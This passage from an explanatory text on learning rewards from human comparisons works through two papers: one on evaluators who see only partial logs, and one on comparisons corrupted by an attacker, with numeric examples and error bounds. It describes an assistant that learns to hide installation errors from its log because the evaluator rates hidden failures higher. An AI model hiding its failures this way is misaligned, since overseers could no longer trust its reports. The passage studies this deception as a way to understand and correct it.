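This evaluator's comparisons cannot distinguish the true returns from the alternative. Under the alternative, logging errors is worth 1.5 and hiding them is worth 5, so even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator may learn to hide errors. A second evaluator with different beliefs could resolve this particular ambiguity. Someone who thought logging 80 percent likely would value a successful installation at 11 under the true returns but 8.6 under the alternative. This works only if both evaluators want the same things and the designer knows what each believes.

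In another example, the ambiguity vanishes. The assistant installs Python, worth 1, and may then install a package called NumPy, worth another 5, while a failed attempt costs 1. The log records failures but not NumPy's success, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped or that it succeeded silently. The other logs supply what is missing. Relative to an empty log, a failure alone rates −1 and Python followed by a failure rates 0, so Python must be worth 1. If the evaluator is 90 percent sure of silent success and rates the ambiguous log at 5.5, the return $x$ of silent success satisfies

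$$0.1\times1+0.9\,x=5.5,$$

which gives the correct value of 6.

The designer has to know the 90 percent figure. If the designer assumed 80 percent instead, the estimate would be about 6.6. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that when the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred returns, but the constant of proportionality can be large. For example, if the evaluator's trust were 10 percent and the designer assumed 5 percent, the estimate would be 11.

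The paper also tested the correction on simulated evaluators in four versions of these two examples. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs found the best plan in every version except the CUDA case with the figures above, while an ordinary learner never found it. In one of the three successes, the theory still left some ambiguity, and the paper attributes that success to luck. Real evaluators would be much harder to model, since their beliefs differ and nobody forms beliefs about the whole state of a computer.

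### When some comparisons are corrupt

Other wrong answers come from careless or malicious evaluators. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects a fixed set of comparisons and changes up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, altering the answers or the recorded descriptions of the runs.

The harm from corrupted comparisons depends on what the data cover. Suppose 50 of 10,000 comparisons involve the shower. An attacker who may change 1 percent of the data can alter 100 comparisons, more than enough to reverse all 50. The learned reward's average error is tiny, but the robot may still go exactly where that reward is wrong.

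Small changes in the answers also affect the estimate more when people nearly always agree. If two returns differ by 5 and $\beta=1$, people choose the better run 99.3 percent of the time. Reversing 1 percent of the answers lowers this to 98.3 percent and the estimated difference to about 4.1. If the returns are equal, the same change moves the estimate by only 0.04. Mandal and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a constant $\kappa$, which is about 150 if returns can differ by up to 5 and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

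The method fits the Bradley–Terry model to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that the model explains best and discards the rest. It then looks for a good policy with an algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. In two of the three versions, it also guards against error by planning for the least favourable plausible reward function.

When all the answers compare the same two runs, discarding the least likely ones can't identify which are false. If 73 of 100 honest answers favour the kitchen, dropping the 5 least likely leaves 73 against 22 and raises the estimated difference from 1.0 to 1.2. The method relies on comparisons that share features, because a false answer about one pair may then conflict with honest answers about others.

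The guarantees limit how far the learned policy's expected return falls short of a target policy's. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features and that episodes last $H$ steps. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Condition on the data | Bound on the shortfall | Reduction in ε that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage ξ | $\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | About 2 times |
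| Relative condition number α | $H^2d\kappa\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon}+H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(\alpha\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ | Up to 16 times |
| Generalised coverage ratio ν | $\nu\kappa H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 4 times |

Uniform coverage requires the compared runs to differ in every combination of features, and $\xi$ measures how much they differ. In the shower example $\xi$ would be very small, so the bound would be weak. The other two conditions are easier to meet because they only require the data to cover what the target policy does, but their bounds shrink more slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls.

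All three bounds are loose. With 10 steps, 10 features, $\nu=1$ and $\kappa$ at its smallest possible value of 4, the last bound is useful only if fewer than about one in 40,000 comparisons are corrupt. The shortfall recurs in every episode until the robot gets better data, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the guarantee allows regret to grow linearly with the number of episodes.

A shared blind spot can corrupt far more answers than that. In the CUDA example, a logged failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5, so with $\beta=1$ a fully informed evaluator would prefer the logged failure 73 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees only the log thinks the hidden failure is worth −2, and so prefers the logged one only 12 percent of the time. At least 61 percent of the answers about this pair would have to change to match an informed evaluator's. If the robot discarded the minority answers, it would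 discard the correct ones.
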